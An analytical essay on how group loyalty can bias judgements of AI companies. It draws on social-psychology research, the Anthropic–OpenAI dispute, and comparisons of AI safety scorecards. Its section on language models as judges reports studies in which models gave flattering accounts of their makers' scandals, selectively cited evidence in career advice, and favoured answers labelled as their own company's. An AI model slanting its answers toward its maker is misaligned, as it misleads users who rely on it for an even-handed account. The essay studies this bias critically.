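People who judge AI developers often favour one of them. They may work for it, own its shares, use its model all day or have friends who admire it. In more than fifty years of studying how people treat ingroups and outgroups, psychologists have found several errors. Any of them could lead a loyal employee to interpret the same facts differently depending on which company they concern.

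The best-known experiments studied schoolboys, students, voters and the two sides of a violent conflict, not AI developers. The results suggest which errors to look for in this field, but they can't show how often engineers, journalists or regulators make them, or how much those errors change a grade or a news report. The evidence on language models is more direct, because researchers have tested how they treat the companies that made them.

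### Taking sides for trivial reasons

In 1971 Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at Bristol, and his colleagues published experiments on how little it takes to make people favour a group. In one, teenage boys said which abstract paintings they preferred. The experimenters told each boy that he belonged to the group that liked Paul Klee or the group that liked Wassily Kandinsky, but they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between pairs of other boys. He knew only their code numbers and groups, and he could not give himself anything.

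Most boys gave more to their own group. Many would even accept less for their own group if that put it further ahead of the other, as if they preferred nine points for their group and five for the other over twelve points each.

Critics suspected that participants in such experiments were acting out of self-interest, because they expected their own group to favour them in return. Karp and colleagues tested this in 1993 by telling some participants that their own payment was fixed, and the favouritism disappeared. In 2014 Balliet, Wu and De Dreu combined 212 results from experiments on cooperation, with both real and artificial groups, and found that people cooperated more with their own group by about a third of a standard deviation. This means that a randomly chosen person dealing with an ingroup member would be more cooperative than one dealing with an outgroup member about 59% of the time,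 compared with 50% if groups made no difference. The three researchers attributed this more to favouring the ingroup than to hostility towards the outgroup.

An engineer who uses one company's model at work could show the same mild preference. She might call that company's vague commitment "promising" and a competitor's equally vague one "evasive". An effect of this size matters most when developers are closely matched, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are on risk assessment. It is a poor explanation for failing grades in almost every domain of a scorecard.

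### Explaining what a rival does

In 1979 the social psychologist Thomas Pettigrew described a more damaging habit, which he called the "ultimate attribution error". People blame an outgroup member's bad behaviour on character, but blame the same behaviour in their own group on circumstances. They credit their own group's good behaviour to character, but dismiss a rival's as luck, an exception or a tactic.

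Pettigrew's paper based its theory on earlier experiments. In one of these, Taylor and Jaggi (1974) asked Hindu office workers in India to explain the behaviour of people in short stories, such as a shopkeeper who was generous or cheated. The workers tended to credit a Hindu's good behaviour to his character and excuse his bad behaviour, but did both much less for a Muslim. Miles Hewstone reviewed the research in 1990 and found only limited support for the full theory, with the pattern varying by the groups and the kind of behaviour.

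Suppose two developers each publish a system card three weeks late. An employee of the first says that his company's safety team was overworked but that the other company doesn't care. When the other company later publishes a frank account of a failed test, he calls it marketing. His judgement may be partly innocent, because he saw his colleagues work through the weekend and couldn't see what the other company's staff were doing. His mistake is to conclude from this lack of evidence that the other company doesn't care.

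Motives are even harder to observe. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked people to rate how much love of their own side and hatred of the other side drove each group in a conflict. Americans rated the motives of the two main political parties, while Israelis and Palestinians rated the motives behind support for violence between Israel and Gaza.

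| Participants | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 American Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three sets of participants thought that love motivated their own side more than hate did, and that hate motivated their opponents more than love did. Palestinians rated their own side's love and hate almost equally, while Israelis saw a wide gap. Waytz and colleagues found no difference between Democrats and Republicans in their supporting analyses.

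In another sample of 498 Israelis, those who more strongly attributed Palestinian violence to hate tended to be less willing to negotiate, though the correlation was modest (−0.23). A final experiment with 331 Americans offered some participants money for describing the other party's motives accurately. Participants without the offer rated the other party's hate at 5.27 and its love at 3.89, while those with the offer rated them at 4.35 and 4.70. The offer may have made participants think harder, or they may have guessed that a charitable answer would earn the money.

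Liane Young, one of the researchers, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on malice. According to Boston College, she said that people see members of their own group caring for each other every day but see their rivals only "during moments of heated conflict".

For AI companies, the equivalents of love and hate are probably "mission" and "greed". An employee thinks that his own company trains ever stronger models because somebody careful has to be at the frontier, and that the competitor does so for money or power. He has sat through his own company's long discussions of risk, but he knows the competitor mainly through its product launches and lobbying. The competitor's employees may well see his company the same way.

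### Judging evidence by its conclusion

In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited people with strong views for or against the death penalty and showed them realistic but invented studies of whether it deters murder. The researchers wrote versions of the same study with identical methods but opposite results. On average, participants in both camps thought a study was better research when its result supported their view.

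*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 American studies of this general kind, with more than 18,000 participants. The average correlation between how well information suited people's politics and how favourably they judged it was 0.245, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in their judgements. The famous original death-penalty experiment, with only 48 participants, had a much higher correlation of 0.643, or about 41% of the variation.

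Even 0.245 may be too high. Published studies averaged 0.266 and unpublished ones 0.139, which suggests that larger effects were easier to publish, although Ditto and colleagues found no sign of this in a separate statistical check. They also estimated that the true effect ranges from almost nothing to about 0.49, depending on the study. Knowing that people are generally biased is therefore little help in predicting how much bias to expect in a particular case.

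Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased (effect sizes of 0.235 and 0.255). But when Ditto and colleagues surveyed 951 visitors to a website, Democrats said the average Republican was much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans said the opposite. *False Equivalence*, a 2019 critique, disputed the finding of equal bias. The reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, urged researchers to stop making broad generalisations that ignore time and context.

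In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests, an Anthropic model did worst in July and an OpenAI model did worst in September. A reader loyal to Anthropic could dismiss the July result because the prompts were faulty, yet accept the September result without asking whether the model had recognised the simulation. A reader loyal to OpenAI could do the reverse. Both tests have real weaknesses, so either reader could be biased without saying anything false, by examining only the unwelcome result closely.

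Geoffrey Cohen's 2003 experiment, one of the 51 studies, is closer to how people judge company documents. He showed Democrats and Republicans a welfare policy and told them that one party or the other strongly supported it. Participants from both parties liked the same policy more when they thought their own party supported it, with a correlation of 0.696 among 79 people. An equivalent experiment for AI would show people the same safety framework under two company names.

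### Treating a company as all of a piece

People also tend to think members of an outgroup are alike. Quattrone and Jones (1980) showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a film of a student making a simple choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people, and asked how many students at his university would choose the same. Viewers generalised more from the one student when he seemed to attend the other university. Later reviews generally found a small effect, and members of small groups sometimes see their *own* group as more uniform.

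A reader who dislikes OpenAI might see a careless post by one of its engineers and conclude that this is how people at OpenAI think. If an Anthropic engineer wrote the same post, the reader might remember several thoughtful people at Anthropic and treat the author as an exception. Thousands of people work at each company, so one post is weak evidence about anyone there except its author.

In the *halo effect*, a general impression of a company similarly distorts judgements of its separate qualities. Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, described the effect in 1920 after studying how army officers rated their men. Ratings of physique, intelligence, leadership and character correlated much too strongly, as if each officer had based all four on a single opinion of the man.

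Barry Staw showed in 1975 how this can mislead people who study organisations. He had small groups of students forecast a company's results from its financial reports, then told each group, at random, that it had done well or badly. Students who were told that their group had done well remembered it as more united, more open and better motivated than the other students remembered theirs. Researchers who ask managers why their company succeeded may get answers distorted in the same way, because the managers already know that it did.

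For an AI developer, the halo might start with an excellent piece of safety research, a likeable chief executive or a well-written model. It could then raise the judge's opinion of the company's security against theft, which the judge cannot see. The opposite can happen to a company whose owner the judge finds obnoxious.

Anthropic had the highest letter grade, or shared it, in all six domains of the 2026 AI Safety Index. This could be a halo effect, in which reviewers' admiration for Anthropic raised its grades in every domain, or Anthropic could have taken more care than its competitors in everything it did. Telling these explanations apart requires measurements that don't depend on reviewers' opinions. FAR.AI's automated attacks, for example, gave no reason to rate Anthropic's safeguards against misuse above OpenAI's.

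### Rivalry and the dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI

Rivals are a special kind of outgroup because they usually share a history. Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw (2010) found that in American college basketball, the strongest rivalries were between nearby, similar teams that played each other often. Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016) linked rivalry to worse behaviour. In Italian professional football, for instance, players received more yellow and red cards when their team faced a rival. These studies concern how competitors behave, not how accurately they see each other, but they are still relevant to what rivals say in public, since a person who badly wants to beat someone may exaggerate on purpose.

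Anthropic and OpenAI fit the basketball description well. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, the companies sell similar products, and each reacts quickly to the other. In late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and hurried out ChatGPT two weeks later, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*.

The dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI turned openly bitter in early 2026. The US Department of Defense and Anthropic failed to agree on terms for military use of Anthropic's models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he was declaring the company a "supply chain risk". After OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an angry memo to his staff, which leaked. He called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater", and described many of the comments made by its chief executive, Sam Altman, as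 "straight up lies" and "gaslighting" (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*). Altman had recently called one of Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising campaigns "clearly dishonest" and accused the company of "doublespeak".

Both men accused the other side of dishonesty, which is a judgement of character. Amodei went furthest when he called the messaging "an example of who they really are". Like the explanations Pettigrew described, that phrase attributes one episode to the other company's nature and leaves out the pressures on it. OpenAI wanted the contract, had days to respond and was dealing with a government that had just punished a competitor. An explanation of this kind can still be correct, and the word "lies" would be accurate if Altman had lied.

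The quotations also don't show that Amodei is the more hostile of the two. He was writing to his employees during a crisis, while Altman was speaking in public about an advertisement. A fair comparison would need a private message that Altman wrote during a similar crisis.

Both companies had also loosened their own rules, Anthropic on pausing development and OpenAI on military uses. An Anthropic employee who attributes Anthropic's change to competition and OpenAI's to bad character is making Pettigrew's error, unless they have separate evidence about OpenAI's motives. An OpenAI employee can just as easily make the same error in reverse.

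The companies also quarrelled about money, where outsiders can check more of the facts. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer told employees that the company considered Anthropic's financial figures inflated. Anthropic counts everything customers pay as revenue, including the share it passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google. OpenAI counts only what remains after it has paid Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and OpenAI's gives $80. Anthropic said that it followed established practice, because it makes the sale and its partners only distribute the product. Daily Sabah reports that the OpenAI messages were partly meant to raise the morale of staff discouraged by Anthropic's growth. The word "inflated" suggests deceit, but an investor can compare the companies by applying the same accounting method to both, without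 deciding who is honest.

The hostility may affect safety as well as reputations. Mint's *How the OpenAI-Anthropic feud could warp the future of AI* argues that it breeds distrust and threatens what agreement there is on safety practices. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the industry would need to "hang tough together" against government interference and feared that this had become less likely. In the Israeli results, too, the people who saw the most hatred on the other side were the least willing to negotiate. In both cases, the distrust might cause the deadlock or be a reasonable response to it.

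### When distrust is justified

Waytz and colleagues used "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, whether or not those answers were wrong. They showed that each side describes the other in a way the other would reject, but did not try to establish which description was correct. Someone who belongs to a group and dislikes its rival can still be right about the rival.

Amodei has reasons for distrust that go back to his time at OpenAI, where he was vice-president of research until 2020. The journalist Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for a report in *The Atlantic*, which Long Yue's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* (2026) summarises in Chinese. Five people told Roose about a 2017 idea to raise money by auctioning the rights to OpenAI's future artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) to governments. Amodei objected in an email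 to executives that this would worsen an arms race. An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling such a system to any country.

Amodei also began to note occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. He once asked for the list of customers approved to try GPT-3, an early language model, and says he later found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. Long says Amodei had come to see Altman as two-faced and manipulative.

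These are better grounds than group loyalty because they concern particular events that other people witnessed and documents might confirm. An outsider can give some weight to the story of the two lists while ignoring "who they really are". But Altman may have had an innocent reason for sending a shorter list, and Amodei, who tells the story, now runs OpenAI's main competitor. The story also dates from 2020 or earlier, so it is better evidence about Altman than about OpenAI's current safety testing.

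Other former employees have said similar things. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a team at OpenAI working on how to control very advanced AI, wrote in 2024 that safety culture there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, which is a reason to treat his criticism with care, but unlike most of OpenAI's defenders, he had seen the company's priorities from inside. Selection is a harder problem, because people who leave a company in protest are the ones who thought worst of it, and they say more in public than colleagues who stayed. Criticism from ten of the 20 people who worked on a project would be much stronger evidence than criticism from ten of 2,000.

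Two people with different past experience can also read the same evidence differently without either being biased. Suppose an anonymous source accuses a developer of hiding a failed safety test. Such an accusation appears in 60% of cases where a developer has hidden a failure, and in 20% of cases where it hasn't, perhaps because somebody misunderstood what happened. Before reading it, one observer thinks there is a 10% chance that this developer hid a failed test. Another, who worked there and saw managers hide bad news, thinks the chance is 50%. After reading it, the first should put the chance at 25% and the second at 75%.

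| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hidden failure, before the report | 10% | 50% |
| Hidden failure and a report | 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 |
| No hidden failure but still a report | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Chance of a hidden failure, after the report | 0.06 / 0.24 = 25% | 0.30 / 0.40 = 75% |

The first observer still thinks the report is probably mistaken, and the second thinks it is probably true. Both reasoned correctly from the same assumptions about how reliable such reports are. If they argued online, each might accuse the other of defending a favourite or attacking a rival.

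Ditto and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of explanation is very hard to rule out, even in experiments. Someone with good reasons to believe that the death penalty deters murder may reasonably suspect a flaw in a study that finds the opposite. They tried to reduce the problem by including only studies with closely matched information and excluding those that measured only people's general opinion on the issue.

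Experimenters can detect bias by changing a group's name and keeping everything else the same. OpenAI and Anthropic differ in both name and history, so somebody who trusts one more than the other may be responding to either. If the second observer formed her distrust by watching managers bury bad news, she has a reason that would count equally against any company. If she picked it up from the way everybody at her new employer talks, she has mainly learned what her colleagues think. Many people's distrust comes from both sources, and they may not know how much comes from each.

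### False balance

People who learn about these errors sometimes overcorrect. They decide that any difference they see between their own side and a rival must come from loyalty, so they call the two equal. This feels modest, but it can be less accurate than their original opinion.

Suppose a perfect audit would put developer A 20 points ahead of developer B on a scale of 100. One of A's employees is mildly biased and thinks the gap is 25. He would be exactly right if he took off five points, but if he declares the companies equal because he no longer trusts himself, his error grows from five points to 20.

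False balance can also come from trying to be fair to each company. A journalist might give every developer one compliment and one criticism, for example by praising xAI's speed and noting that Anthropic's models are expensive. Readers would not learn that xAI's model was far easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's or OpenAI's in FAR.AI's tests, a difference the journalist could report without taking sides.

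The aim is a *symmetric standard*, a criterion fixed in advance and applied in the same way to every developer. Developers can still score very differently on it. Even if liberals and conservatives are equally biased on average, one side may be right about a factual question, such as whether a policy reduced crime. Similarly, Anthropic's admirers and OpenAI's admirers could be equally loyal even if one company's safeguards were plainly better.

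Some people overcorrect by being harder on their own side. An employee who wants to seem independent may criticise her company for a delay that she would forgive in a competitor. Readers tend to trust criticism that goes against the critic's interest, usually with good reason, but they can trust it too much when the critic is partly trying to appear fair.

### Language models as judges

Many people now ask chatbots to summarise news about AI companies, and researchers use language models to grade other models' answers. The companies that make these models have an interest in the results.

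Group bias in language models extends beyond AI companies. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have had only their initial training on text, produced more positive sentences about the ingroup and more negative ones about the outgroup. So did some models with further training. In their 2023 preprint, which covered 56 models, Hu and colleagues found biases about as strong as those of humans. Careful choice of training data reduced these biases substantially. These patterns in how models write about "us" and "them" don't show that a model favours its maker.

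Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, came closer to that question by telling GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, either that it was ChatGPT or that it was Google's Gemini. They had it match good and bad words with one of two company names. When told it was ChatGPT, it favoured OpenAI over Google 98% of the time. When told it was Gemini, it did so 10% of the time, so its answers followed the name in its instructions rather than its real maker.

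The identity a model was given also affected its judgements of safety. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of a medical chatbot for a hospital on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave an average of 4.77 if the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave 4.57 and 5.12. Instructions to be neutral made little difference in the tests that included them. An older Gemini model was less consistent, and rated a chatbot that ran on Claude as safer even when the model was told it was Gemini. Companies have since replaced all these models.

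*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports the most direct test of newer models. It asked 21 models from seven AI companies about 206 negative news stories involving those companies, using 25 types of question, such as whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the chief executive. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper published their hypotheses and method before running the test, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

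A model might describe its maker favourably because it describes every company favourably, or because its maker's scandals are minor. Finke and Casper control for both. Suppose that, on a favourability scale from 0 to 1, a company's models score 0.60 on stories about their maker and 0.50 on stories about other companies. If other companies' models score 0.56 and 0.50 on the same two sets, most of the 0.10 gap comes from the stories. The partiality is roughly (0.60 − 0.50) − (0.56 − 0.50) = 0.04.

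| Company | Partiality towards itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance. In one answer, xAI's Grok 4.3 discussed a report that Grok had looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering a political question. Grok 4.3 called xAI's response a "net positive" and recommended no change in how the user dealt with the company. For each of the four companies, the newest of the three models tested was the least partial. Newer models may really be fairer, or they may behave better because they recognise that they are being tested.

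The figures compare models only with one another, so if every other model were too harsh on Anthropic, Claude would look biased in Anthropic's favour even if it were fair. Finke and Casper also can't say why the four companies' models behave this way. A company might have trained its model to protect the company's reputation, or might have caused the bias by accident, for example by training on employees' writing. They point out that, under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should be even-handed on political and social topics but also quite cautious about harming Anthropic's reputation. Those instructions can conflict when the news about Anthropic is bad.

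In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in questions that were not about a company's conduct. They asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's model showed no such bias, and Google's was slightly biased against Google.

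In another test, a user asked for research on whether interesting work matters more than pay and promotion. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a better one, which makes a dull offer easier to accept. Claude Fable 5 cited that paper in 50% of its answers when the dull offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. A user who saw only one answer couldn't notice this difference. Claude Fable 5 did mention a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its answers about an offer from Anthropic, while most of the other models almost never mentioned one.

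Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank companies. They developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude models first, which probably makes Claude look worse than the others. The two studies also differ on OpenAI, whose models showed bias when discussing scandals but not in forecasts or career advice, so a model's bias on one task seems to be a weak predictor of its bias on another.

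Both studies suggest that when models act as graders, their bias comes mostly from seeing the company's name. Betley and colleagues asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to pick the best of four answers. A single model had written all four, but a file labelled them as the work of different models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On mathematical problems, Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on everyday questions but not on the mathematical ones. On the everyday questions, the bias disappeared when the researchers told both agents to load only the questions and answers. Finke and Casper's graders, which were not told which model had written each answer, also showed no bias.

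Anthropic usually took the same precaution in its 2025 exchange of tests with OpenAI. A user who asks a chatbot which AI company is safest can't hide the names, because the chatbot needs them to make the comparison.

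## How far the ratings agree and what their disagreements show

One grader's ranking might reflect that grader's loyalties, but this is a less likely explanation if several graders work separately and reach much the same order. July 2025 is a good test because five developers then appeared on three current scorecards. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute released their ratings on the same day, according to TIME, and Zach Stein-Perlman had updated AI Lab Watch four days earlier.

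| Developer | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | AI Safety Index, Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% (1st) | 27% (1st) | 2.64 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) | 2.10 (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) | 1.76 (3rd) |
| Meta | 22% (3rd) | 5% (4th) | 1.06 (5th) |
| xAI | 18% (5th) | 3% (5th) | 1.23 (4th) |

Anthropic came first in all three ratings. The Future of Life Institute noted in *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* (2025) that SaferAI had the same top two as the Index. The graders disagreed most about Google DeepMind, which they ranked second, third and fourth, and Meta, which they ranked third, fourth and fifth.

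The ratings also differed on how far apart the developers were. Meta's score was 63% of Anthropic's at SaferAI, 40% in the Index and 19% on AI Lab Watch. Someone who read only AI Lab Watch would think Meta was hardly trying, rather than just some way behind the leader, as it was in SaferAI's ratings.

### Working out the rank correlation

A *rank correlation* is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The usual formula, Spearman's, is

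ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of companies, d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. For SaferAI and AI Lab Watch:

| Developer | SaferAI rank | AI Lab Watch rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
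| Total | | | | 6 |

With five companies, n × (n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The squared differences between SaferAI and the Index also add up to 6, giving the same correlation of 0.7. AI Lab Watch and the Index agree slightly more closely, with a total of 4 and a correlation of 0.8.

Even high correlations like these are weak evidence of agreement when only five companies are ranked. Of the 120 possible orders of five companies, 14 have a correlation of 0.7 or more with any given ranking. Random rankings would therefore agree as closely as those of SaferAI and AI Lab Watch about 12% of the time. Researchers conventionally want that chance to be below 5%, which requires a correlation of at least 0.9 with five companies.

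The order of two developers with similar scores can also change the correlation a lot. SaferAI put Google DeepMind two points behind Meta. If the two had swapped places, SaferAI's correlation with AI Lab Watch would have risen from 0.7 to 0.9. In the scores that Stelling and colleagues published for SaferAI that December, the gap had narrowed to one point.

The correlation also depends on which companies are included. AI Lab Watch and the Index both scored DeepSeek below the other five companies. Including it raises the correlation between the two ratings from 0.8 to 0.89 (1 − 24/210), although their rankings of the other five differ as much as before. Adding several other obviously weak companies would make the agreement look even stronger.

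The agreement on first place is a little more impressive, because three random rankings would put the same company first only one time in 25.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

The graders might also agree because they share sources. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute used material from SaferAI and Stein-Perlman. At least some of the overlap is older, since the frameworks domain of the Institute's Summer 2025 edition had the same four headings as SaferAI's ratings.

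Suppose two graders each have a 70% chance of correctly picking the safer of two companies. If they work independently, they are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.49 / 0.58, or 84%. If the second grader always copies the first, the chance stays at 70%. If the second copies half the time, the chance is about 75%.

The Institute copies far less than that. Safety frameworks make up a sixth of a company's overall score, Stein-Perlman's record of safety research informs one indicator out of 37, and the reviewers set their own grades. A much larger overlap comes from the companies, because all three scorecards rely heavily on what developers publish. A misleading document could lead every grader who read it to agree on the same mistake.

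### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings of six prominent agencies and divided their disagreement into three parts:

- *Scope* is what a rater decides to include. One agency might count lobbying while another leaves it out.
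- *Measurement* is how a rater assesses something that others also include. Two agencies might judge working conditions differently because one counts lawsuits and the other counts staff departures.
- *Weight* is how much each item counts towards the total.

Berg and colleagues found that measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Three scorecards and five developers are far too few for a similar calculation about AI, and the percentages might be different. But these three categories can still help explain why Google DeepMind and Meta changed places.

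Most of that disagreement seems to come from differences in scope. SaferAI graded only safety frameworks. On AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind led Meta by 16 points, and about 70% of that lead came from risk assessment and safety research, two categories that depend mainly on tests and research papers that SaferAI did not consider. Google DeepMind scored 29% for risk assessment against Meta's 1%, and the category had a weight of 27%, so it contributed 28 × 0.27 = 7.6 points to the lead. Safety research contributed another 3.9 points (28 × 0.14).

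The Index shows the same pattern. It and SaferAI nearly agreed when they graded the same subject, safety frameworks. In Summer 2025 the Index gave Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI a D+ in that domain, and SaferAI scored them 20%, 22% and 18%. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta in the Index came from other domains, above all information sharing, where it got a B and Meta a D.

SaferAI's earlier ratings also suggest that scope affects the results. For its first ratings, in October 2024, SaferAI considered everything that companies had published, and Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). When SaferAI later looked only at frameworks, Meta scored higher. The narrower scope may not explain the whole reversal, because the companies' documents had changed and SaferAI's method had become more detailed. Siméon Campos,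 SaferAI's founder, told TIME that Google scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the ratings left out many of its safety efforts. Both could be right, because a company can do safety work that its policies don't commit it to.

The raters also disagree somewhat over measurement. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta the highest score of any company, 41%, for modelling how risks could lead to harm, because its framework describes specific threat scenarios. They marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". In 2026 the Institute's reviewers, using SaferAI's indicators, gave Google DeepMind a C for its framework and Meta a C-. They too praised Meta's threat modelling, but thought its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. Google DeepMind had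 also updated its framework by then, so the reviewers may have been grading a better document.

Weights matter least, except where companies have almost equal scores. Google DeepMind does better than Meta at treating risks, which SaferAI weights at 25%. If SaferAI raised that weight to about 33% and split the rest evenly among the other categories, Google DeepMind would move ahead of Meta. On AI Lab Watch, giving all seven categories equal weight would leave the top three in the same order and bring Meta and xAI level at about 4%. Stein-Perlman calls his weights "largely judgment calls" and says he endorses his words more than his numbers.

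Berg and colleagues also found a *rater effect*, similar to a halo effect, in which an agency's overall view of a firm influenced the scores it gave that firm in particular categories. The Summer 2025 grades allow a small check for this. Anthropic scored much higher than OpenAI overall in the Index, but both received a C for their frameworks, and SaferAI put them only two points apart. Admiration for Anthropic therefore doesn't seem to have raised its framework grade. It might still have raised its governance grade, which was an A- to OpenAI's C-, but this can't be checked the same way because neither of the other scorecards covers the same topics.

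If scorecards differ in scope, the reader can choose the one that covers their question. A regulator enforcing written commitments would learn more from SaferAI, and a researcher looking for an employer that publishes safety work would learn more from AI Lab Watch. If scorecards measure the same thing differently, at least one may be wrong, and the reader has to check the evidence. If they weight the same factors differently, the reader has to decide what matters most.

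More research won't necessarily bring the ratings closer together. Berg (2025) points out that ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome. Lenders can eventually see whether borrowers with poor credit ratings failed to repay. AI safety ratings have a similar problem to ESG ratings, because nobody can yet check them against a record of AI catastrophes.

Ratings can still be informative when they disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores contain some information despite the noise. They oppose forcing agencies to use one standard method, because that would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate.

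Across the three scorecards of July 2025, Anthropic has an average rank of 1.0, OpenAI 2.3, Google DeepMind 3.0, Meta 4.0 and xAI 4.7. Averaging noisy ratings like these reduces the effect of mistakes that graders make separately, but not of mistakes they share.

That order is least certain at the bottom. Only the Institute ranked xAI above Meta in July 2025, and it did so again that December. Axios reported that by July 2026 Meta had risen from sixth to fourth in the Index and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The reviewers may have come to agree with the other graders, or the companies may have changed. The two new indicators may also have affected the ranking.

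### How far different weights can change the order

Readers can apply their own weights to the Institute's published letter grades. Meta and Z.ai are a good example because each scores higher than the other in at least one category. In Summer 2026, Meta got a D- for current harms and Z.ai got a C-, which are worth 0.7 and 1.7 on the Institute's scale.

| | Current harms | Average of the other five domains |
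|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0.7 | (1.3 + 1.7 + 0 + 1.3 + 1.3) / 5 = 1.12 |
| Z.ai | 1.7 | (0 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) / 5 = 0.34 |

If current harms have a weight of w and the other domains share the rest equally, the totals are:

Meta: 0.7w + 1.12(1 − w)

Z.ai: 1.7w + 0.34(1 − w)

With equal weights for all six domains, Meta leads Z.ai by 1.05 to 0.57. If current harms count for 60%, Z.ai leads by 1.16 to 0.87. If w is the weight on current harms, the two companies are equal when w = 0.78(1 − w), which gives w = 0.78 / 1.78, or about 44%.

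Current harms make up 44% of the weighting, about four times as much as any other domain. That would be a strange choice for someone worried mainly about losing control of AI, but not for an official who protects children online. One of the Institute's reviewers called Meta "notorious" for problems with children's safety and mentioned a jury finding of $375 million.

The 44% is approximate because each letter grade covers a range of scores. Averaging the letter grades gives Meta 1.05 and Z.ai 0.57, but their published overall scores are 1.32 and 0.88. All nine companies' published scores are higher than their letter averages, which suggests that the Institute rounds down when it assigns letters. If so, a C- could stand for anything from 1.7 to just under 2.0. Given such ranges and the published overall scores, Z.ai overtakes Meta somewhere between 38% and 49%.

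No weighting of the letter grades puts OpenAI above Anthropic at the top of the Index. Anthropic has the better grade in four domains and the same grade in the other two, so OpenAI could only tie, and only if the four domains where Anthropic leads had zero weight. The averages behind the letters differ slightly, because the Future of Life Institute says OpenAI led in risk assessment, where both companies got a C+. That lead must be small, since a C+ covers a range of only about 0.4 points. On these averages, OpenAI could come first overall only if risk assessment had a weight of at least 57%, with the rest shared equally among the other domains.

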